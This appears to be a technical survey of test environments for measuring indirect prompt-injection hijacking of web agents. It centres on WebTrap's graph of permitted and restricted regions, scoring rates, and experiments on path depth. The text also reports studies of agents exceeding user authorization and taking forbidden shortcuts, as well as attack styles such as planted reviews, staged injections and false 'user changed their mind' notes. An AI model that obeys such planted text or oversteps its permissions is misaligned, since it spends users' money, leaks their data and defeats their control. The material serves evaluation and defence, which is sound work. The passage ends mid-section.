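# Test environments for measuring prompt-injection hijacking of web agents

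## How a web agent is hijacked and what a test needs

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser on someone's behalf. The user types a request, and the model reads pages and chooses each click, keystroke or navigation until it judges the task finished. Strangers write much of the text it reads, including product reviews, forum posts and comments on software projects. Anyone who can post such text can plant instructions for the agent in it, which is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker has hijacked the agent if the planted text causes it to start pursuing the attacker's goal.

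Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model retrieves. They demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant, among other systems. Researchers had previously mostly pictured a malicious user typing into the model directly. The paper argued that retrieving outside text blurs the line between data and instructions, and that an attacker no longer needs direct access to the model. To measure how often this works on a web agent, experimenters need a website on which they control every page. The meaning of the resulting percentages depends heavily on how that site is designed.

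### Why text on a page can act as an instruction

Suppose a user asks whether a certain dentist has good reviews. The agent opens the dentist's page and reads the patient reviews, but in one of them somebody has written a request to book an appointment. The agent has done its job if it reports on the other reviews, but if it books the appointment, a stranger has spent the user's money. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) explains the attack with nearly the same example, using a health app instead of a web page.

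The agent works in a loop. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, a set of working websites for testing agents, describe each turn of it. The agent has the user's request, the current observation (the page's address, the open tabs and the page content, as text or as a screenshot) and a record of what it has already seen and done. From these it picks an action, the site's own code turns that action into a new state, and the new state produces the next observation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, write the same loop compactly:

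$$a_t = \mathcal{A}(h_t), \qquad h_t = \{x, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t\}$$

Here $x$ is the user's request, $o_t$ the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $\mathcal{A}$ the agent. Once the agent has opened the dentist's page, $h_t$ contains both the user's question and the stranger's request in one sequence, and the agent has no reliable way to treat the first as an instruction and the second as data. If the agent keeps its whole history, the planted text stays in $h_t$ at every later step.

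Databases once had a weakness similar to prompt injection. Attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them, until programmers adopted queries that keep commands and data apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this remedy doesn't carry over to language models. A model only predicts the next token (roughly, the next fragment of a word) from all the text so far, so it has no built-in distinction between commands and data for a fix to enforce. Developers can train a model to favour the user's words, or mark page content as data, and both may lower the risk, but he thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever remove it. If he is right, tests should measure how often an agent is hijacked and under what conditions.

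### Harmful users and honest mistakes

An unwanted booking can also come about in other ways, and a test of hijacking has to keep them out of its count.

A user may ask for harm outright. The harmful instruction then comes through the channel the agent is supposed to obey, and a test must check whether the agent refuses. In direct prompt injection, a related case, the attacker alters the user's request. Wang and colleagues run it only as a reference condition, because it gives the attacker far stronger access than a reviewer on a shopping site has.

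The agent may also simply make a mistake. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues that involved no attacker, GPT-4 wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible, mostly because its instructions told it to stop when a task could not be done. Their human volunteers, computer science students, completed only 78.24% of the tasks they tried. Half of the human failures came from misreading the request or from leaving the answer or the work incomplete. An agent that errs this often will sometimes do something harmful without an attacker, so the final state of a website doesn't show whether hijacking caused the harm.

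### What a test has to fix in advance

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) builds its tests around the "hijacking scenario", in which an agent working on a legitimate user task encounters data designed to divert it to a malicious one. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a CAISI technical post from January 2025, counts the agent as hijacked if it completes the malicious task. So a test needs a user task and an attacker goal, and the agent must be able to carry out the attacker's goal. When Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4 draft attacker instructions, about 30% lacked some necessary detail. For instance, an instruction to sell Bitcoin didn't name the currency to sell it for. An agent would have stopped to ask, and the test would have recorded its question as resistance. The researchers filled in the missing details by hand.

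A test also needs a threat model, meaning assumptions about what the attacker can do and know. Wang and colleagues let their attacker write product reviews, ratings and sellers' descriptions, but not change the shop's code, the agent's standing instructions or the browser. They reason, and this seems right, that a test that lets the attacker rewrite any part of a page measures a danger that no real reviewer or seller poses. *WebTrap* (2026) sets the limit by dividing the site into a user area, which the attacker can see, and a restricted area, whose contents the attacker cannot see.

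Knowing the names of the model and the user barely helps an attacker, but using a wrong name roughly halves the success rate. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AgentDojo*, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tools, by varying how the planted text addressed the model and the user. The attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases with generic forms of address and in 47.7% with both names correct. The rate fell to 23.2% with the wrong user name and to 23.7% with the wrong model name. Knowing the model's particular weaknesses helps much more. CAISI and red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it) from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some user tasks and tried them on others. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. A success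 rate is therefore almost impossible to interpret without a description of the attacker's effort.

The remaining choices are how to reset the sites before each run and when to stop the run. An agent that deletes a forum post changes the forum for the next run, so Zhou and colleagues package each site with its database in a container, a self-contained copy that the tester can discard and replace in a few seconds to a minute. Their runs end when the agent announces that it has finished, after 30 actions, after three invalid actions in a row, or when the agent repeats one action more than three times on an unchanged page. These limits can change the result of a hijacking test, because a run that hits a limit while the agent is halfway through the attacker's goal counts as a failed attack.

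Finally, a test needs a scoring rule. An agent can complete a task in many ways, so Zhou and colleagues check the result instead of the list of clicks. If the task was to post a question in a certain forum, a program finds the latest post and checks its location and text. GPT-4 judges free-form answers, and it agreed with a human on 39 of 40 examples, but that check involved no attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoid using language models as judges because text that hijacks the agent may also hijack the judge, and the most successful attacks would then be the most likely to corrupt their own scores.

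### Four rates on ten runs

Researchers in this field often use four rates. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no injected text on the site, and utility under attack is the same share with injected text present. The intermediate attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent starts to pursue the attacker's goal. The end-to-end attack success rate is the share in which it completes that goal.

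For example, a tester might run each of five invented user tasks on the dentist's website twice from the same starting state, once without the planted request for an appointment and once with it.

| User task | Clean run: user task done | Attacked run: attacker goal begun | Attacked run: attacker goal completed | Attacked run: user task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
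| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | no | no | no |

Benign utility is 4 out of 5, or 80%, and utility under attack is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The agent began the booking in tasks 2, 3 and 4, so the intermediate rate is 60%. It finished the booking only in task 3, so the end-to-end rate is 20%. In task 2, it opened the booking form and then went back to the user's question. Task 3 is the worst case for the user, who gets a correct answer and has no reason to suspect anything. Debenedetti and colleagues count a user task as solved under attack only if there are no harmful side effects. Their rule would exclude task 3 and lower utility under attack to 40%.

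Task 5 shows why a test needs clean runs. The agent fails it even without an attack, but someone who saw only the attacked runs would blame the attacker for both lost user tasks. Clean runs also show whether the agent ever books appointments by accident, and they help testers avoid mistaking an incompetent agent for a safe one. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often botch the attacker's task even after the injection has worked. A low end-to-end rate is therefore poor evidence of resistance when benign utility is also low.

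One clean run per task is still too few. A model can act differently on identical input, so the failure on task 4 might be due to chance. The same variation helps an attacker who tries repeatedly. When CAISI tried each of five attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

### From simulated tools to working websites

The earliest of these tests, by Zhan and colleagues, paired 17 user cases with 62 attacker cases, for 1,054 test cases in total, and used no website. Each user case involved a tool that fetches outside content, and the attacker cases consisted of 30 of direct harm and 32 of data theft. Each test case starts as if the agent had already called the right tool and received a tampered reply, and the score depends on what the agent does next. GPT-4, prompted to reason before acting, followed the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases, and in 47%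 when a stock phrase reinforced it. These percentages exclude agent responses that the researchers could not classify, such as badly formatted ones.

This kind of simulation can understate how hard it is to steal data. In the data-theft cases, the agent must fetch the private data and then send it to the attacker. Without the stock phrase, GPT-4 took the first step in 32.7% of cases and, in 97.7% of those, went on to the second. But the second step was easy because another copy of GPT-4 simulated the tool's reply and supplied the data. On a real site, the agent would have to find the right page and form, and it could get lost or return to the user's task along the way.

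Debenedetti and colleagues added a persistent environment of emails, calendar entries, files, bank transactions and other data, which the agent reads and changes through function calls. The attack under test inserts its text at placeholders in this data. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of calls, which helps the designers put placeholders where the agent will look. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment: 40 × 6 for office work, 21 × 5 for the messaging service Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking, or 629 cases in all. Full pairing makes it possible to tell a hard attacker goal from a vulnerable user task. However, the 629 cases share only 27 attacker goals, so they are not fully independent.

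Two small programs score each case. One uses the agent's answer and the state of the environment before and after the run to return a yes or no for the user task, and the other checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. With GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, while one travel goal, which required both booking an expensive hotel and emailing the user's personal details, never succeeded. The agent often did one of the two, but a yes-or-no check counts a partly completed attack as a failure.

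Still, an agent in this benchmark calls named functions, so it never has to find a link and has no back button. To test agents that navigate web pages, researchers turned to WebArena, which Zhou and colleagues had built before either benchmark to find out whether agents could do web tasks at all. It has a shop with about 90,000 products, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop-management system, all running on the tester's own machines. Zhou and colleagues avoided live websites because those block bots and change without warning, which spoils comparisons over time. Injection tests also need isolation because text planted on a public page could reach other people's agents, and a hijacked agent logged in to a real account would do real damage.

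Security researchers have since planted text on copies of real websites, and some generate new sites together with programs that inspect the final state. Wang and colleagues used WebArena's shop and wrote 264 attack cases, 22 templates for each of 12 product categories. They tried them on two browser agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 3,168 attacked runs. Indirect injection achieved the attacker's objective in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. The agents had to get through a working shop, so they faced the obstacles that a simulated reply removes, and the attacks still succeeded about half the time.

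## A test site built as a graph with a permitted and a restricted region

On a working shop or code-hosting site, the user and the attacker often need the same pages. An agent may open the account settings because the user asked it to change a password, or because planted text asked it to create an access key, and the tester can't tell which from the page's address. *WebTrap* avoids this problem by using a purpose-built site where no user task requires the pages that serve the attacker. In one of its test cases, the permitted region is a travel booking site and the restricted region is a simplified version of GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. The user wants the exact title of the page where hotel guests can ask for separate cooking utensils, while the attacker wants a deploy token, a credential that gives software access to a code repository. One link on one travel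 page leads to GitLab, and the user's question gives the agent no reason to click it.

Researchers modelled websites as graphs well before hijacked agents were a concern. *End-to-End Goal-Driven Web Navigation* (2016) treated a site as pages joined by one-way links, with a fixed start page and an agent that never sees the whole graph. At each page the agent either follows a link or stops. An agent with unlimited moves could always succeed by trying every page in turn, so the paper capped the number of links the agent could follow from each page. *WebTrap* also has a start page and a cap on links, and adds region labels and a way back from every page.

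### Region labels and the bridge

The formal description of the site has five parts:

$$\mathcal{E} = (G, \phi, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{M})$$

In the graph $G$, $V$ is the set of pages and $E$ is the set of links. Every page belongs to exactly one of two regions, the permitted region $V_U$ ($U$ for "user") or the restricted region $V_R$, and the function $\phi$ labels each page $U$ or $R$ accordingly. On page $v$, the agent sees $\mathcal{O}(v)$, which consists of a title, body text and a set of navigation buttons. The set of actions it can take there is $\mathcal{A}(v)$ (here $\mathcal{A}$ stands for actions, though earlier it stood for the agent). $\mathcal{M}$ holds the records a tester needs to generate, score and repeat the experiment. The region label isn't part of $\mathcal{O}(v)$, so the agent has to infer from a page's content whether the page is permitted.

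A further condition governs how the regions connect:

$$\exists!\,(a_R, e_R) \in V_U \times V_R \quad \text{such that} \quad (a_R, e_R) \in E \ \wedge\ (e_R, a_R) \in E$$

The symbol $\exists!$ means "there is exactly one", so the formula requires exactly one pair of a permitted page $a_R$, the anchor, and a restricted page $e_R$, the entry page, with a link in each direction. Those two links form the bridge. The formula alone would still allow a one-way link from some other travel page into GitLab, but the paper rules this out by stating in words that no other link crosses between the regions.

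With the bridge in place, entry becomes a single event that a program can find in the log. Suppose a run starts on a travel page and at some point reaches GitLab. Take the first GitLab page in the log. The page before it was a travel page, and the only link from any travel page to any GitLab page is the bridge, so the agent must have just clicked it. If $v_t$ is the page at step $t$, the moment of entry is

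$$t_{\text{in}} = \min\{t : \phi(v_t) = R\}$$

and nobody has to interpret what the agent was trying to do in order to find it. Exits work the same way. An agent that leaves GitLab comes back to the travel page from which it entered, with as many clicks left to the user's answer as it had before. On an ordinary site a diverted agent might come out nearer to its goal or further from it, and the tester would struggle to separate the cost of the diversion from the luck of where it ended.

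All of this assumes that the agent moves only along links. An agent that types the address of a GitLab page gets there without crossing the bridge. *WebTrap* therefore ends each user request with a rule that the agent may move only by clicking buttons on the page, and may not type or edit addresses or use a search box. This safeguard is weak because the rule is part of the same request that the attacker is trying to make the agent depart from. Testers can also check the log for jumps, which appear as two consecutive pages with no link between them.

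### Growing the permitted region

A program builds the travel site from source material, a maximum depth $D$, a maximum width $W$ and a random seed. It creates the start page and then works outwards one level at a time. For each page on the current level, it chooses up to $W$ successors from the source material and creates a page for each. It gives each new page the label $U$ and a path name made of the parent's path plus the link text. It then writes the page's visible content and adds a button for it to the parent page. It stops after $D$ rounds.

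Each new page also gets a return edge to its parent (called a recovery edge in the paper), which the agent sees as a "Back to parent" button. Without return edges, an agent could not recover from a single wrong click, so a low score would mostly reflect its luck at the first few forks. A diverted agent could also never resume the user's task. The button always leads one level up, unlike a browser's back button, which leads to the last page visited and would send an agent that had just left a wrong branch back into it.

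The program then gives each terminal page, where a route ends, a marker that the scoring program uses to verify arrival. It also records where each page came from, its path, its link text and whether it would be a suitable target.

A user task has three parts, $g_u = (s, y_u, \phi_u)$: a start page $s$, a target page $y_u$ drawn from the suitable ones, and the requirement $\phi_u$ that the agent answer a question. A language model generates the question from the target page, so that the agent can answer it reliably only from that page. To pass, the agent must reach the target page and answer correctly. It fails if it guesses a plausible page title without opening the page, or if it opens the right page but misreads it.

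*WebTrap* uses three sizes of site, all with $W = 2$. If every page above the last level has two successors, the number of pages doubles at each level, and the total is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^D = 2^{D+1} - 1$$

| Setting | $D$ | Pages, at most | Terminal pages, at most | Clicks to visit every page and return to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 127 | 64 | 252 |
| Medium | 8 | 511 | 256 | 1,020 |
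| Long | 10 | 2,047 | 1,024 | 4,092 |

These are upper limits, because $W$ caps the number of successors and a page may have fewer. The last column follows from the return edges. A full tour uses every link once in each direction, so the number of steps is two fewer than twice the number of pages. On the long site, an agent therefore cannot try every page under any ordinary step limit and has to choose links by reading their text.

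Wrong turns have a simple price. An agent that goes $j$ pages into a wrong branch needs $j$ clicks to get there and $j$ more to get back, or $2j$ in all. A detour through the bridge works the same way if the agent goes $k$ pages deep into the restricted region and leaves by the return edges. A run that ends on the target page then takes

$$D + 2w + 2k$$

clicks, where $w$ is the total depth of its wrong turns. On the long site, a run with one wrong turn of three pages and a detour of four takes 10 + 6 + 8 = 24 clicks. The paper puts tasks in its environment at about 20 steps, against about 7 in WebArena and 2 to 3 in *InjecAgent*. Since even on the long site the answer is only ten clicks from the start, that figure presumably includes wrong turns or the detour itself.

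A tester can change $D$ without adjusting any other setting by hand. But a larger $D$ means more clicks, more page text in the agent's history and more forks where the agent can go wrong, so any of these could cause a difference between the short and the long site.

### Turning an attacker's goal into a chain of pages

The restricted region is built from a list of attacker goals. For the web version, these goals come from WASP, a benchmark on copies of real websites. The researchers wrote the page sequence for each goal by hand, and a program assembles the sequences into a working region. The program first creates the entry page $e_R$ and labels it $R$. If there are several goals, the entry page leads to a hub from which the agent can reach each of them. The program then turns each goal into a chain of pages linked by actions, ending with a page that marks completion. For example, to create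 a token, an agent might go from the hub to a list of existing tokens, then to a form, then to a confirmation.

The program labels every page in the chain $R$ and adds the page's visible text and a return edge. If the goal includes a variable value, such as a token or the contents of a form, the program fills in a fixed value that the scoring program can check for. Finally, the first program adds the last page, or the page with the decisive operation, to a list of attack targets and records what counts as success there. Some goals only require reaching the page, while others also require certain content or a certain action.

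In the paper's notation, an attacker goal is $g_a = (a, e, y_a, \phi_a)$, where $a$ is the anchor on the travel site, $e$ is the entry page, $y_a$ is the page the agent must reach, and $\phi_a$ is the test for the final operation. Each test case pairs one user task with one attacker goal. Each length setting has 42 such pairs, 24 with GitLab goals and 18 with goals from a copy of the forum site Reddit.

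The attacker's side stays the same in all three settings, so if attacks succeed more often on the long site than on the short one, a change in the attacker's workflow can't be the reason. The researchers deliberately made the chains easier than they would be on real GitLab, so that an agent that had accepted the attacker's goal wouldn't look safe merely because it got lost in the menus. This suits a study of whether agents can be diverted, but the share of agents that finish the job on this site is probably higher than it would be on real GitLab.

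### Folders in place of pages

*WebTrap* applies the same design to a file browser. Folders and files replace web pages, opening a folder replaces clicking a link, and going up one level replaces the "Back to parent" button. The agent sees its current path, the folder's contents, any readme text and the files it can read. The bridge is an ordinary-looking subfolder that leads to sensitive files.

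One model can cover both websites and folders because its construction steps aren't specific to web pages. The steps use four functions, which turn raw material into standard nodes, produce what the agent sees, list the available actions, and write the result to files that the test software can run. To switch from web pages to folders, the researchers replace these functions and leave the rest unchanged. Folders arguably suit the model better than websites do, since a file system is already a tree in which every folder has one parent.

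In the file version, the attacker goals come from the data-theft cases in *InjecAgent*. The agent must find a sensitive file, read it and then send its contents out with an email tool. Sending the email happens outside the graph, so the tester needs a record of tool calls as well as a record of places visited. The email is also better evidence of hijacking than a visit to a restricted folder. An agent might open the wrong folder by mistake, but it is unlikely to email a sensitive file to a stranger by accident, and no user task in the file version involves the email tool. There are only 20 test cases, so each one changes a success rate by five percentage points.

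### When a run counts as a mid-task hijack

*WebTrap* describes the aim of its attack as making the agent enter the restricted region mid-task, complete the attacker's goal there and then resume the user's task. It scores the ideal case by asking whether the same run completed both goals. With $C_g(\tau)$ equal to 1 if run $\tau$ completes goal $g$, and $\tau^a$ standing for a run on the attacked site, the condition is

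$$C_{g_a}(\tau^a) = 1 \quad \wedge \quad C_{g_u}(\tau^a) = 1$$

The left-hand clause requires the agent to reach the target page $y_a$ in the restricted region and pass the test $\phi_a$ for the final operation. Crossing the bridge or opening the form isn't enough. The right-hand clause requires the agent to reach the user's target page and answer the question correctly. Both clauses refer to the same $\tau^a$, so a single run must complete both goals to count as a hijack of this kind.

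The formula doesn't specify an order, but a web agent usually has to do anything it does for the attacker before it gives its answer. In a typical list of actions, such as the one in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), the agent answers with a stop action that also ends the run.

This condition is much narrower than hijacking in general, which only requires the agent to start pursuing the attacker's goal. A small invented site illustrates the difference. Home links to Rooms and Meals, and Meals links to Menus and Allergens. The bridge joins Meals to a restricted page called Admin, which leads to a token form and then to a confirmation page. The user's answer is on Allergens. The attacker wants the agent to reach the confirmation page and has planted text on Meals.

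| Run | Pages in order | Clicks | Attacker goal completed | User task completed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stays on task | Home, Meals, Allergens | 2 | no | yes | not met |
| 2. Detours and resumes | Home, Meals, Admin, Form, Confirmation, Form, Admin, Meals, Allergens | 8 | yes | yes | met |
| 3. Enters and never resumes | Home, Meals, Admin, Form, Confirmation | 4 | yes | no | not met |
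| 4. Wanders in and leaves | Home, Meals, Admin, Meals, Allergens | 4 | no | yes | not met |

Run 2 costs six clicks more than run 1, which is the $2k$ of the earlier formula with $k = 3$. In run 3 the attacker has the token and the user has no answer, yet the run fails the condition just as the harmless run 1 does. A tester who reported only the condition would make an attack look weaker the more often it caused agents to drop the user's task. So the tester has to count attacker goals completed without the user's task as well, and *WebTrap* does this by sorting every attacked run into one of four outcomes:

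| | User task completed | User task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker goal completed** | dual-goal success (run 2) | attack only (run 3) |
| **Attacker goal not completed** | user only (runs 1 and 4) | both fail |

The end-to-end attack success rate is the sum of the top row, and utility under attack is the sum of the left-hand column. Neither determines the top left cell, the share of runs that complete both the attacker's goal and the user's task. If half of all runs complete the attacker's goal and half complete the user's task, the share that complete both could be anything from zero to 50%. Multiplying the two rates gives 25%, but that is correct only if the two outcomes are independent, and a detour that uses up steps makes the user's task harder to finish. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) avoid multiplying rates for the same reason. They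 study agents that exceed their permissions with no attacker present, and they directly count the runs that complete the task without a violation.

*WebTrap* also reports results in which each test case gets three trials and counts as a success if any one of them succeeds. Under this scoring, a case can count as a success for both the user's task and the attacker's goal even if no single run achieved both. This happens, for example, when an agent does only the user's task in one trial, only the attacker's goal in another, and neither in the third. The four-way count avoids this problem because it classifies each run separately. For the long site, it covers all 126 runs, three for each of the 42 pairs.

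An "Attack only" result can arise in several ways. The agent may have stopped on the confirmation page, as in run 3, or run out of steps on the way back. It may also have returned to the travel site and resumed the user's task, but given a wrong answer. The condition counts the agent as having resumed only if it completes the user's task, so the tester needs the log to distinguish these cases. If the last page of the run is labeled $R$, the agent never left the restricted region. If it is labeled $U$, the agent came back across the bridge, and the tester can check what it did next. "Both fail" needs similar care because it includes tasks that the agent would have failed on a clean site.

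Run 4 raises a different problem because it shares a cell with run 1, although the agent went somewhere it had no reason to go. *WebTrap* uses a language model to judge which runs count towards the intermediate attack success rate. At each step, the judge is given the user's goal, the current page, the agent's next action and the agent's stated reasoning. A run counts as soon as the judge classifies the agent as compromised at any step.

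A judge can detect behavior that the bridge can't register, such as an agent starting to follow the attacker's directions while still on the travel site. But the judge reads the page where the attacker planted the text, and Debenedetti and colleagues avoided such judges because of this weakness. The judge is also the same model as the default agent under test, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, so the two may share blind spots. Printing the number of bridge crossings next to the judge's verdicts would take little work, and a large disagreement between them would be worth investigating.

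### Static pages and forbidden shortcuts

The site's pages are static, so no database behind them changes when the agent acts. The agent "creates a token" by following the right pages to the confirmation. Every run therefore starts from an identical site, and scoring is fast. Going back is also harmless, which is often not true on other sites. *WebOperator* (2025), a search method for web agents that needs to return to earlier states, separates actions with temporary effects from those that change stored data. An agent can usually reverse temporary effects, but changes to stored data may be irreversible. On a real site, an agent that created a token and then returned to the hotel pages would leave a working token behind. The graph can record that the agent resumed the user's task, but it can't represent whether the agent undid the damage.

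Working agents often use typed addresses, which the ban rules out. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) describes a search limited to one city and a handful of filters. An agent that clicks has to open the location field, type, accept a suggestion and then go through each filter menu. A single typed address can replace all of these steps, although the paper reports that this method fails most often because the agent invents plausible but wrong addresses. *WebTrap* needs the ban because an agent that could guess the address of the user's target page would reach it in one step on both the long and the short site, and $D$ would no longer control path length. Its findings about path length therefore apply most directly to agents that navigate by clicking, and less to agents that type addresses.

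Because no user task needs GitLab, a defence can get a perfect score by never crossing the bridge. That defence would be useless on a real account, whose owner sometimes wants a new token. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) uses a test site where the signed-in user can give an outside program access to an account. The instruction to give access appears only in a planted note in the attack runs, and in the user's own task in the control runs. Hossen's server-side check, which compares each request with what the user's task named, blocked the unauthorised action in all 70 attack runs and allowed the authorised one in all 73 control runs. The *WebTrap* graph could support the same comparison if some user tasks led across the bridge, but entering the restricted region would then no longer be a sign that something had gone wrong.

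Sometimes a permitted and a restricted action share a page. In another of Hossen's controls, the user asked the agent to approve a program's access to one account, but the page requested access to a different one. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in 5 of 5 runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The right and wrong approvals would have used the same button on the same page, so a label on the page couldn't have distinguished them. Region labels work when harmful actions have their own pages, as the researchers arranged for the travel site and GitLab.

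### Entering without an attacker

An agent may also cross the bridge without having been hijacked. The link exists on the clean site too, because the attacker only adds text. In the travel example, the anchor is a page about allergen information and the user's question is about avoiding cross-contamination, so an agent looking for the answer is quite likely to come across the link. A lost agent that tries every button will eventually click it.

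Agents overstep their permissions even without an attack, and in some tests they do so often. Cao and colleagues gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a permitted route to the goal and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks took a shortcut in 43% to 61% of runs. The test was designed to provoke shortcuts, and an automatic filter kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took one. As the paper acknowledges, these rates are therefore a poor guide to everyday use. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%).

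The travel site should produce fewer such cases. In Cao and colleagues' tasks, the forbidden shortcut helps with the user's request, whereas GitLab doesn't help answer a question about hotel kitchens. This is a guess, because *WebTrap* scores its clean runs only for benign utility and doesn't report how often agents crossed the bridge when no injected text was present. An agent that entered GitLab on a clean site and came back with the right answer would count as a success.

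Accidents hardly affect the end-to-end rate, because an agent is very unlikely to create a token with the right name and permissions by chance. They matter more for the intermediate rate, where entering the restricted region can be enough to count. In a hypothetical test where agents entered the region in 40% of attacked runs and 5% of clean runs, the injected text would account for roughly 35 percentage points.

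Two other studies report clean runs, but their zero counts are less informative than they look. *Silent Egress* (2026) measures whether planted text makes an agent send data to an attacker's server. The agent never contacted that server in 120 runs on harmless pages, but those pages presumably didn't contain the server's address, so the agent could hardly have contacted it by chance. Hossen found no unauthorised request in 92 clean runs, but in 72 of them the link to the approval page was missing. The other 20 still had the link to the settings page, so they are the fairer comparison with a bridge that stays open. With zero requests in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level.

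For *WebTrap* the check would take almost no extra work, since the clean runs already exist and a program only has to search their logs for the label $R$. One clean run for each of the 42 test cases at a given length would give a usable first estimate. If none of them crossed the bridge, the true rate of accidental entry could still be as high as about 7%. That would be small compared with an intermediate rate of 80% or 90%, but not compared with one of 10%.

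## Experiments on path length, injection position and step limits

Researchers use "depth" for several quantities. Path depth is the number of forward clicks from the start page to the page with the user's answer. Injection depth is the step at which the agent first reads the planted text. "Depth" can also mean the step limit, which is how many steps the tester lets the agent take in a run. All three tend to change together because on a longer site the answer is further away, the attacker's text may be too, and the agent comes closer to its limit.

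*WebTrap* varies path depth on its graph. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) varies injection depth and the step limit one at a time, but its agents alternate reasoning with tool calls and never open a web page. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, looks for a correlation between attack success and run length without varying injection depth or the step limit in isolation.

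| Experiment | What changed | What stayed fixed | What is still mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WebTrap* | path depth of 6, 8 or 10 | links per page, the attacker's pages, the model | distance to the bridge, amount of text read |
| Rashidi, position | injection depth from 1 to 5 | tasks, planted wording, limit of 5 turns | whether the agent ever reaches the text |
| Rashidi, limit | 3, 5 or 7 turns | tasks, planted wording, the model | tasks too short for the limit to matter |
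| Nguyen and colleagues | models, tasks and attacks | the program that runs the agent | step limits that differ by task |

### Path depth on the graph

*WebTrap* runs its 24 GitLab and 18 Reddit cases at each path depth, mainly on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. One of the attacks is a hand-written template from WASP that assumes the attacker knows the user's request. With one trial per GitLab case, it gave these results:

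| Path depth | Attacker goal completed | Rate | 95% interval | User task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 of 24 | 29.17% | 15% to 49% | 24 of 24 |
| 8 | 6 of 24 | 25.00% | 12% to 45% | 16 of 24 |
| 10 | 14 of 24 | 58.33% | 39% to 76% | 10 of 24 |

The Wilson intervals, which suit small samples, are wide, and those for the shortest and longest sites overlap. If length made no difference, a gap at least this large between depths 6 and 10 would occur by chance about 8% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The figure is about 4% for depths 8 and 10, but that comparison selects the lowest and highest of three results. The Reddit cases show no comparable rise, with 2, 1 and 3 successes out of 18.

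The other attacks add some support. On GitLab, *WebTrap*'s own attack, which plants up to three texts along a route to the bridge, succeeded in 12, 14 and 16 of 24 cases as the site got longer. A template attack that falsely states that the user has changed their mind succeeded in 1, 2 and 9. Six of the seven attacks succeeded more often at depth 10 than at depth 6, and the seventh never succeeded. But all seven ran on the same cases, so a quirk of the long site would have helped all of them.

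In the four-way count, which combines GitLab and Reddit, the hand-written attack's successes still rose clearly, from 12 of 126 runs at depth 8 to 33 of 126 (26%) at depth 10. But the single-trial results for the same 42 depth-10 cases show 17 successes (40%). The paper doesn't explain how it chose the single trial, and 58.33% is probably higher than the attack's typical rate on the long GitLab cases.

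Even if the increase is real, path length may not have caused it. In the paper's worked example, the bridge is seven clicks from the start, deeper than any page on the short site. On the short site, the bridge and the attacker's last text must therefore be somewhere else. So the experiment is evidence of a difference between these particular sites, probably a real one between depths 8 and 10, but not of a steady rise in risk with each additional click.

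An earlier pilot tested harmless detours, using a planted note with instructions to visit one other page, or follow a chain of several, and then return. The researchers took 50 samples of each kind at depths 6 and 10. Agents made both kinds of detour and returned at both depths, though less often when the detour had several steps. With 50 samples, a rate near 50% has a margin of about 13 percentage points either way, compared with about 19 for 24 cases. The pilot is fairly convincing evidence that agents can be diverted and then resume their task, but it provides little evidence about harmful goals.

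The paper proposes a mechanism for the effect of depth. In the file browser, the researchers gave the model a navigation history that either followed the correct path or had already entered a wrong branch. They measured how often the agent continued along the given path and whether it could tell if the path was right. With deeper histories, the agent generally continued more often in both conditions. It also became worse at recognising correct paths and better at recognising wrong ones. The paper treats the decline in recognising correct paths as a weakening of judgement that attackers can exploit. But both recognition trends would also appear if the agent became more inclined to answer "wrong path", without getting any worse at telling right from wrong. The paper links these measurements to hijacking by pointing out that attack success also rises with depth, but that is the pattern the measurements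 were meant to explain.

### Detours and abandoned tasks

The four-way count also shows how often hijacked agents went on to answer the user. Each row below covers 126 runs, and "staged" means *WebTrap*'s own attack.

| Attack and path depth | Both goals | Attacker's goal only | User's task only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged, 8 | 30 | 33 | 32 | 31 |
| Staged, 10 | 60 | 12 | 42 | 12 |
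| Hand-written, 8 | 8 | 4 | 87 | 27 |
| Hand-written, 10 | 22 | 11 | 43 | 50 |

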